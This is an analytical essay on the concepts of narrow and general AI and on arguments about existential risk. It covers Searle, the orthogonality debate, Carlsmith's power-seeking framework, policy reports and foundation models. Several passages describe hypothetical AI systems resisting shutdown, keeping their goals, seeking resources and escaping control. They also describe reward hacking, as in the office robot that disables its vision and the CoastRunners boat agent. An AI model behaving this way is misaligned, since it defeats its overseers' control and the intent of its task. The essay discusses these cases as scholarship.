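Searle argued that a machine's lack of a mind does make a difference to risk. He did so in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. According to COVE's online summary, *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*, Searle distinguished what exists regardless of what anyone thinks from what exists only relative to an observer. He put human consciousness in the first group and computation in the second, because when a computer adds 2 and 2 and displays 4, the output means nothing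 until a person interprets it.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the passages on danger at length. Searle's reasoning there has four steps.

1. Superintelligent computers could set out to destroy us on their own only if they had real motives for doing so.
2. Without consciousness, no motive is real.
3. Computers aren't conscious. People design them to behave as if they had a psychology, but there is none behind the behaviour.
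4. Superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are therefore not a real danger.

Searle argued directly that computers pose no threat because they have no minds, without claiming that they are narrow or perform badly. The third step of the argument is close to what he meant the Chinese room to establish, and we can grant it here. The second step is plausible if "motive" means something that a conscious being feels.

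The first step is the weak one, because the classic argument doesn't require a motive of that kind. MIRI contrasts a Hollywood version, in which machines become more like people until they feel anger or greed and rebel, with Bostrom's version. In Bostrom's, machines become better at planning and science, and treat people as resources or competition because the highest-scoring plans happen to do so. Searle's objection works against the Hollywood version but not against Bostrom's.

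MIRI quotes a reply to other sceptics in which Stuart Russell, one of the textbook authors who redefined "weak AI", put the point mathematically. He argued that if a system can affect *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a program runs a factory and its objective covers only output and cost. If dumping waste in a river saves even a little money, the program's best plan may be to dump all of it, and this could happen without the program being hostile to fish or even representing them.

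Software can do damage even when neither the program nor its programmers are malicious. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million, which its programmers hadn't intended. The software had no general abilities, so the case doesn't show that a program could evade people who were trying to stop it.

In the review, Searle also denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess against Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI answered by imagining a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care about which outcomes the computer promotes and how good it is at bringing them about, and hardly at all about whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

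Searle's own 1980 paper supports this reply, because it allowed for a mindless robot that behaved exactly like a human. Such a robot could also behave like a dangerous human. Searle came close to saying so in the 2014 review, where he wrote that one can easily imagine people programming robots to kill every human they recognise.

But the 1980 concession only removes an objection; it doesn't show that a superintelligent machine is feasible, or that one would seek resources or resist being switched off. A defender of Searle could say that the important phrase was "all by themselves", because programmed machines do what people designed them to do and have no reason of their own to go beyond that. Whether a system built for one purpose would adopt plans its designers never considered depends on how it works, and we can investigate that without settling whether it is conscious.

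### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon accept that both premises of their short version of the argument are true when interpreted charitably. They object that each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence, which would make the argument invalid. The claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control concerns "general intelligence", meaning human intelligence in a much greater amount. The orthogonality thesis concerns "instrumental intelligence", the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.

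They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, starting with general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could realize this is a poor way to spend a life. A machine that greatly exceeded people in nearly all fields should be able to do the same, so it's no longer obvious that it could have just any goal.

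Next, suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already have this at a superhuman level, yet they don't threaten humanity. A chess program represents only the game. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as electricity supplies, its opponents' psychology and its own survival. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between narrower and wider "frames" as a mark of general intelligence. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

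Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a vastly improved AlphaGo. The classic argument assumes that this system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. It also seems to assume that the system would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it shouldn't stab people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that could reach the first two conclusions would never reach the other two.

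Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. They think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if it is badly designed or misused. They also admit that they may be mistaken, and say the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Whether one sense of "intelligence" is enough

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine would be able to think about ethics and might reflect on its final goal. But to decide whether a different goal would be better, it needs a standard of comparison, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is the goal it already has.

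A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips each goal would lead to. Keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to more. In one of Häggström's exceptions, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip in its path unless it adopts the new goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

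Häggström also answers the charge that the machine's thoughts stop at an arbitrary point. A system might be able to consider a statement without being able to conclude that it is true, and a more intelligent system should be less likely to accept a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine whose only standard is winning at Go, the statement that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and have no reason to care, just as a person can know a religion's dietary rules without following them.

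Häggström acknowledges that the reply depends on a view about morality. It would fail if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn what it is, and any such agent that learned it had to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the objectively right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have a moral reason to turn us into something that can feel more of it.

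Häggström also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why a paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so can't really have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that a superintelligent machine can have stable final goals, which is part of what is in dispute.

A single sense of "intelligence" makes the argument valid, provided that it includes breadth. Müller and Cannon list Legg and Hutter's definition among the instrumental ones, but that definition already refers to achieving goals in "a wide range of environments". A broad instrumental intelligence can consider off switches and power stations as well as chess moves, so it can have the wider view that the objection requires, while still evaluating everything by its existing goal. Müller and Cannon's "general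 intelligence" adds a tendency to revise one's goals for moral reasons. People have this tendency to some extent, but nobody has shown that every broadly capable machine would have it.

Their objection is much stronger against a careless version of the argument, which cites AlphaZero's superhuman play as evidence that superintelligence is near and then imagines AlphaZero seizing the electricity grid. A valid version of the argument may still have false premises. Real systems may have muddled or changeable goals, as people do, in which case Häggström's reasoning about a machine with one fixed standard would apply only loosely.

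The double meaning probably explains little of the wider disagreement about extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' statements on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests aren't a representative sample, and across all topics the speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so differences in definitions are easy to miss.

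### Versions without the word "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that anyone can measure. Chalmers avoided this dispute by basing the self-improvement argument on two abilities, G and H. G is "self-amplifying", meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is an ability we care about for other reasons, such as doing science or making weapons.

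1. We can create systems with more of G than we have ourselves, and G is self-amplifying.
2. Large enough increases in G bring increases in H.
3. So, unless something intervenes, G will grow enormously and H will grow with it.

G might be programming ability, for example. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can write one better still, programming ability could explode. The first step therefore doesn't require a system to be good at poetry, diplomacy or driving. In principle, the process could begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself.

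Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (first circulated in 2021) takes a similar approach to the whole argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite it among works on how AI might disempower humanity. Carlsmith describes the systems of concern by three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means modelling the world well enough to represent what the system could gain from power over people and its surroundings.

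These properties separate the level, autonomy and breadth that "general intelligence" had combined. Advanced capability concerns level of performance, and only on some tasks. Agentic planning is a form of autonomy. Strategic awareness is the part of breadth that the fourth premise requires, the ability to take account of off switches, money and people. None of the three requires consciousness, so Searle's objection doesn't apply. Müller and Cannon's doubt remains, but it becomes the straightforward question of whether a strategically aware planner would change its objectives for moral reasons, which can't be settled by defining a word.

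Automating AI research would be enough for the second premise if the proportionality thesis holds for research ability, but it wouldn't be enough for the whole argument. A system could design AI better than any laboratory yet be unable to plan beyond its next experiment and have no information about the people who run it. It would improve AI quickly but have no plans for escaping control, so in Chalmers's terms G would have exploded without H.

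The missing abilities could arrive in two ways. First, skill at AI research might bring other skills with it, since it involves programming, planning and predicting the results of experiments. Chalmers treated the strength of such correlations as an open question, and observed that a correlation found among people need not hold among machines. Second, the research system might stay narrow but build a broad one. For example, a system that could not persuade people might design one that could. An explosion in H therefore requires G to correlate only with the ability to create systems that have H.

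People might prevent the second outcome by choosing what the research system builds, and Eric Drexler later proposed dividing such work among separate AI services. But the research system's narrowness would give no protection if its designers wanted broader products or didn't notice how broad those products had become.

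## 2014 to 2019: present AI is called narrow, and safety is called a distant problem

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, when the most celebrated AI systems were learning to play games. Each could match or beat people at its own game and do nothing else, so it was accurate to call them narrow. Governments were starting to write AI policies around then, and many experts told them that the dangers Bostrom described would come from general AI, and that general AI was decades away.

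### Why one algorithm produced many specialists

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, first became known for a program that learned to play old Atari video games. The program received only the screen pixels and the score, and tried joystick moves until it found ones that raised the score. By 2015, DeepMind had used the same algorithm and settings on 49 games. In 29 of them, the program's score was more than 75% of a professional games tester's.

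But the researchers trained a new neural network for each game. A network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Training it on a second game changes those numbers, and the network usually loses its skill at the first game, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) only by playing against itself.

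1. The network takes in a position and produces **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
2. The program runs 800 simulated lines of play from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't tried often. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, **π**.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, *z*.
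4. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the error *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term of the error is small when the forecast is close to the real result. The second is small when the network's move probabilities are close to those from the search. The last term discourages very large parameters, and *c* sets how strongly.

None of these steps depends on which of the three games the program is playing. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be "general *and* strong". "Strong" here just means good at the game, and "general" describes the method.

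Each time, the method produced a system specialized in one game, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random parameters. The copies don't even have the same inputs and outputs.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Layers of input describing the position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can choose between | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
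| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

The chess network therefore can't take in a Go position. Even if someone redesigned it to do so, its parameters would contain only what it had learned from chess. The search also needs a perfect model of the rules, which programmers supplied for each game.

AlphaZero is consistent with Newell's inverse relationship between a method's generality and its power, because each trained network, like DENDRAL, relied on a huge amount of specialised knowledge. But AlphaZero generated this knowledge itself, in hours, whereas DENDRAL got its knowledge from people. After AlphaZero, "narrow" still described each trained system well, but it was a poor guide to how much work it would take to build the next one.

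### Four policy documents

Governments and their advisers were also defining narrow and general AI in these years. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of 17 experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, came out in September and was the first in a series of reviews based at Stanford University. The White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) a month later. In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018). The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence set out its terms in *A definition of AI* (2018), which it revised in April 2019.

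| Source | Narrow AI | General AI | Equates narrow with weak? | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | Addresses specific areas, such as translation or driving | A future system at least as advanced as a person across all cognitive tasks | No | Should have little effect on current policy |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence | No formal definition, but describes existing systems as specialised | No formal definition, but finds no "general purpose" AI yet | No | No imminent threat to humankind |
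| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Performs specific tasks, sometimes better than people | Has, or convincingly simulates, the full range of human intellectual abilities | No | Less important than "mundane" risks |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence | Performs one or a few specific tasks | Can perform most activities that humans can | Yes | Not discussed |

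The White House document describes a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and its covering letter calls it very unlikely that machines will match people's broad abilities within 20 years. But its advice on risk relies on a different argument, the National Science and Technology Council's view that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. Under these policies, the government would deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term ones. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called this result "very promising".

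That argument could work even if general AI were close, provided the same policies suit both cases. This is doubtful for measures that take years to arrange and do little about everyday faults, such as an international agreement on what to do if a system escapes its developers' control.

The Stanford panel placed every system, from a thermostat to a human brain, on a spectrum that includes scale, speed, autonomy and generality. It therefore treated generality and autonomy as separate properties, and its reassurance about risk was mostly about autonomy. Nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and the panel thought nobody was likely to do so soon. Its finding of no imminent threat covered only the period up to 2030 and excluded military uses. The panel's overview went further and suggested that a race of superhuman robots is probably not even possible.

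The Lords committee used "AI" to mean the narrow kind unless it said otherwise. It discussed superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its examples included prejudice in automated decisions, criminal misuse and large companies' control of data.

Only the European group merged the two pairs of terms. Under the heading "Narrow (or weak) and general (or strong) AI", it treated "weak" and "strong" as older names for the same things, explaining that researchers had used them in the early days of the field. Mission Villani (2021), from a French government inquiry, makes a similar mistake when it says that programs are called weak because they can perform only one delimited task. It illustrates the resulting "artificial stupidity" with a program trained to tell cats from dogs, which will label a human face as one or the other. McCarthy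 found the same fault in MYCIN, and it is a real danger of narrowness.

The European group defined general AI as a system that can do most human activities, but it also listed self-awareness and the ability of a machine to define its own purpose among the capabilities general AI needs. A machine with that range that had no self-awareness and took all its goals from people would meet the definition but lack two of the listed capabilities. Someone who checked only for self-awareness could miss the arrival of such a machine.

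All four documents also lacked a category between the specialised systems of the time and a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. A system that did thousands of tasks, some well and some badly, would fit neither description. If officials expected AI to move straight from one to the other, they had little reason to plan for anything in between.

### The argument for postponement

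People who thought catastrophic risk could wait usually relied on an argument like this:

1. Today's AI systems are narrow.
2. Only general systems could cause the kind of catastrophe that Bostrom described.
3. General systems are far off.
4. Nobody needs to work on a danger until it is fairly close.

The best-known version of the argument that safety was a distant problem came from Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In 2015, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was still optimistic about what AI could soon do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2016 prediction that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought.

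The argument doesn't depend on confusing narrow AI with Searle's weak AI, because "narrow" and "general" can refer to breadth throughout. Its first premise was true in 2015, and its second is plausible given how much breadth Bostrom's argument requires. The remaining parts to assess are the forecast and the unstated rule about when to start work on safety.

Expert forecasts gave the third premise only partial support. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. The White House report states that general AI was at least decades away, but a footnote says expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries later. A median forecast of even odds by 2050 leaves a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive earlier.

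The fourth premise is weaker, because when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. If a danger is 30 years away and a solution takes 25 years to develop, work has to start within five years. Stuart Russell pointed out that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years before working on a solution. He also revised Ng's comparison, saying that AI researchers were more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe there.

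Someone who favored waiting could reply that astronomers know what an asteroid is made of, while nobody in 2015 knew how general AI would work, so early research might be wasted. The best answer to this objection was to find safety problems that researchers could already study in existing systems.

### Faults that narrow systems already had

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argued that people could discuss AI accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

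- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and people don't have time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
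- Distributional shift: the robot learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two cases arise because the designers have given the robot the wrong objective. In the third, they can judge its behaviour, but doing so often enough is impractical. The last two arise from how the robot learns, even if its objective is correct.

Simple solutions often create new problems. Designers could avoid side effects by penalising the robot for any change from the room's original state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop other people from changing the room. They could instead use a measure from information theory to penalise it for having a lot of influence, but a button that cuts off power to a million homes would count as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

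In December 2016, OpenAI described a real case of reward hacking by an agent it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

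This agent was very narrow, since it played one game, had no knowledge of anything else and had not chosen its own goal. The European group had likewise described current AI systems as pursuing goals that people set, while noting that some had more freedom to decide how to reach them. The boat agent had enough of that freedom to go wrong.

The case refutes the claim that there was nothing yet to study, but not the second premise of the argument for postponement, since the boat harmed nobody and couldn't have stopped OpenAI from ending the experiment. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a system may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They expected the problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex environments. Whether solutions found in simple systems would still work in those conditions was a separate question.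 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks had not adequately addressed.

### Mitchell on narrow progress

Success at games also encouraged the opposite mistake of treating each victory as evidence that general AI was near. Mitchell lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so any advance on a specific task is a step towards general intelligence. IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson as a "first step", and others used similar words for Deep Blue and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

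The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. According to Mitchell, the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, which McCarthy had also thought was missing from expert systems. If so, we can infer little from success on narrow tasks about when general AI will arrive. This supports the third premise of the argument for postponement, but only by undermining one kind of evidence against it.

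The later program AlphaZero supports Mitchell's view of Deep Blue. It learned several games without the handcrafted chess knowledge or specialised search techniques of earlier chess programs, so this ability did not come from perfecting those techniques.

GPT-3 is a much worse example. OpenAI and other companies built its successors by extending the same basic approach, training a single network on huge amounts of text, and those systems could write software, solve mathematical problems and use other programs to carry out long tasks. Whether or not one calls them general, GPT-3 was a step towards much greater breadth. It also wasn't clearly narrow itself, since one trained network could translate, summarise and answer questions, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for every game.

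An advance on one task is good evidence of wider progress only when the method behind it also works on other tasks. Mitchell's warning is still useful to anyone who treats a high test score as proof of the ability the test is named after, because a system may have found a shortcut that works only on that test.

### Did the word "narrow" delay safety policy?

The best study of policymakers' definitions of AI from this period doesn't support the simple account that governments put off working on catastrophic risk because experts had told them AI was narrow.

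In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed two samples of AI researchers (98 and 86 people) and examined 40 policy documents published by governments, companies and other organisations from 2017 to 2019. They sorted definitions of AI into those that compare machines with human thought or behaviour and those based on an ideal standard, such as achieving a specified goal as well as possible.

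Researchers preferred the ideal standard. Of the 18 who wrote their own definitions, 72% used it, and 65% of the second sample chose a definition of that type as the best. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions compared AI with people. Another 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Krafft and colleagues feared that policymakers who thought of AI as humanlike would focus too much on hypothetical future machines and too little on existing ones, such as software that matches faces to police photographs. This is the opposite of the claim that policymakers' definitions of AI made them neglect the future. The study is limited evidence for either view because it didn't sort definitions into narrow and general, included very few written definitions, and didn't measure whether a document's definition affected what any government did.

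Governments also had reasons to wait that didn't depend on the word "narrow", including public concern about more immediate problems. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes President Obama's 2016 remark that most people worried about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity. The researchers surveyed in the first study by Krafft and colleagues had similar priorities. 83% agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI, and 82% said the same of economic inequality, but only 42% said so of threats to humanity's existence.

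Another reason was fear of losing the benefits. The Stanford panel warned that inappropriate regulation would be a "tragic mistake". The Lords committee wanted Britain to become a leader in AI, and thought existing regulators could handle it in their own sectors without new AI-specific laws. Officials may also have wanted to avoid causing alarm. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected this was why the White House had reported comparisons between AI and mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He offered no direct evidence of the officials' motives.

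Some politicians kept calling to wait after AI systems became much broader, which suggests that the label "narrow" was not the main cause of such calls. In 2024, the chair of another Lords committee warned against missing the opportunities of large language models out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", the law firm Burges Salmon reports. In January 2026, the government told the Lords that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were both matters of debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The government still planned to rely mainly on existing regulators.

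But in 2023, a year after ChatGPT showed the public how broad a single system could be, the British government founded an institute to test advanced models for serious risks. By 2024, according to the technology lawyers' association SCL, the same Lords committee was complaining that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The timing suggests that officials' beliefs about the breadth of AI did affect policy, although the new systems probably changed those beliefs, rather than a new definition.

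## 2020 to 2026: foundation models and the dispute over whether they are general

The policy documents of 2016 to 2019 had no category for a system that did thousands of tasks, some well and some badly. OpenAI described such a system, the language model GPT-3, in May 2020. It could translate sentences, answer trivia questions, correct grammar and add two-digit numbers, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Researchers soon disagreed about whether such models were general, and they still disagreed after newer models no longer had most of the weaknesses that started the dispute.

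### How predicting words produced breadth

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next in a document, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The aim is to reduce the average of this quantity over a huge collection of text:

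loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

The vertical bar means "given". With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model assigned the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

Predicting the next token is one task, but doing it well requires many abilities. To continue "The capital of Peru is", a model needs a fact. To continue "Twelve sheep and nine more make", it needs some arithmetic, and the ability to translate helps it predict an English sentence that comes just after its French version. No one has to label these as separate tasks. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, and books and websites contain examples of almost everything that people do in writing.

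GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues showed that people could set it a new task without retraining it. They put a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and let it continue. One of their illustrations begins with an instruction to translate English into French and goes on:

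- sea otter => loutre de mer
- peppermint => menthe poivrée
- plush girafe => girafe peluche
- cheese =>

If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese", the natural continuation is "fromage". The model's parameters don't change, so if someone replaces the list with misspelt words and their corrections, the same model will correct spelling instead.

GPT-3 was better at arithmetic when the prompt included solved examples. It got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17.

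Even with 50 examples, GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications and 9% of five-digit additions right. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length, so GPT-3 had learned something less reliable than that rule. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing.

### Foundation models

In 2021 a large group at Stanford University named such systems "foundation models". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. They might adapt it by training it a little more on examples of one task, or by writing a prompt. The definition doesn't require human-level performance, autonomy or a mind.

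The Stanford group considered "general-purpose model" but thought the term didn't convey that these systems are unfinished. The word "foundation" implies something to build on. One company can adapt a model to summarise contracts, and another can adapt the same model to tutor children.

This arrangement affects risk in two ways. First, every product built on the underlying model may inherit its flaws, a danger that the Stanford group discussed under the name "homogenization". Second, a product with a narrow purpose can contain a broad model, so calling the product "narrow" describes its intended use and is a poor guide to what it can do. For example, a shop may intend its customer service assistant only for questions about deliveries, but if the assistant runs on a language model, a customer may be able to get it to write software.

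Foundation models didn't fit the older definitions. By the standards of the European Commission's expert group, GPT-3 could do far too many tasks to be narrow, but it did too many of them badly to be general. It didn't fit Kurzweil's definitions either, since both required a machine to match people at whatever it did. A system could now be broad but mediocre. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI had allowed for this, but few people had planned for it.

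### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2023 by grading performance and generality separately, with six levels for performance and two columns for generality. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are their placements as of September 2023.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples |
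|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
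| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. To be competent at writing English, for example, a system must do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. To be placed at a level in the general column, it must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some.

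Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were already competent at short essays and simple coding, but still at the emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their scheme therefore classed the same model as "Competent Narrow AI" for a few tasks and "Emerging AGI" overall. This describes an uneven system fairly, but it also applies the term "AGI" to systems that are only about as good as an unskilled person.

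The scheme distinguishes levels of performance much more finely than breadth. It can separate a decent chess program from an unbeatable one, but it might put a system that did 60 kinds of office work in the same category as one that also did all of physics.

Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They consider what it can do easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. They also discuss "strong AI" as one of nine earlier ways to define AGI. They quote Searle's definition accurately, but they treat strong AI as a kind of system, one "possessing consciousness", and suggest that it might be a path to AGI. In Searle's paper, strong AI is a claim about programs, and a claim can't be a path to AGI. This slip doesn't affect their own definition, which leaves out consciousness.

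"Levels of AGI" also argued that the order in which a system acquires its skills could matter for safety. A model that became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning might be dangerous even if its overall level was fairly low. A single grade for the whole system would not reveal this, so the paper recommended that developers publish a model's level in each skill.

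### Is breadth enough?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the textbook that redefined "weak AI", argued that AGI had already arrived. They held that generality is the key property of AGI and that the best language models had it. The models could discuss a huge range of topics, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and learn tasks from a few examples.

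Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports how Agüera y Arcas defended this view in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas considered a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general. He described language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He acknowledged that this is not true of people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to use words and still play chess or do mathematics.

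Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but reply that it needs a standard of performance. For them, a model that can attempt a proof or a program but often gets it wrong isn't yet general enough. The two sides mostly disagree about where to set that standard, and in 2023 they could have agreed on every test result. Morris and colleagues even included the essay's definition in their own scheme, under "Emerging AGI".

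The computer scientist Yann LeCun has objected to the word "general". On the Lex Fridman podcast in 2019, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't imagine most of the tasks we are unable to do. He gave the example of the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If a surgeon shuffled them all in a fixed random order, the signals would carry the same information, but LeCun thought the person would never learn to see properly, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points on the retina. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to a later version of this argument by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do anything.

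LeCun's argument works against anyone who treats people as an example of unlimited generality. Goertzel had partly conceded that they are not when he chose the term "AGI". But LeCun's argument has little effect on the arguments about AI risk. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that surpasses people in nearly every field that matters to them. If people are specialists in surviving among other people on this planet, a machine that outperformed them at this would be dangerous even if it handled images with shuffled pixels badly.

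### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks a list of a system's skills can't measure its intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from that practice.

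On this view, skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence on its own, since developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. AlphaZero's chess network trained on 44 million games, and a person would have to play about 1,500 games a day for 80 years to match that. A strong human player has learned far more from each game, so by Chollet's standard the person is more intelligent, even though the program wins.

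Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made a similar complaint about the models of 2026. According to Musser, Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading, without having to take in the whole internet. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, is based on success in many environments and includes no separate penalty for the amount of practice a system needed.

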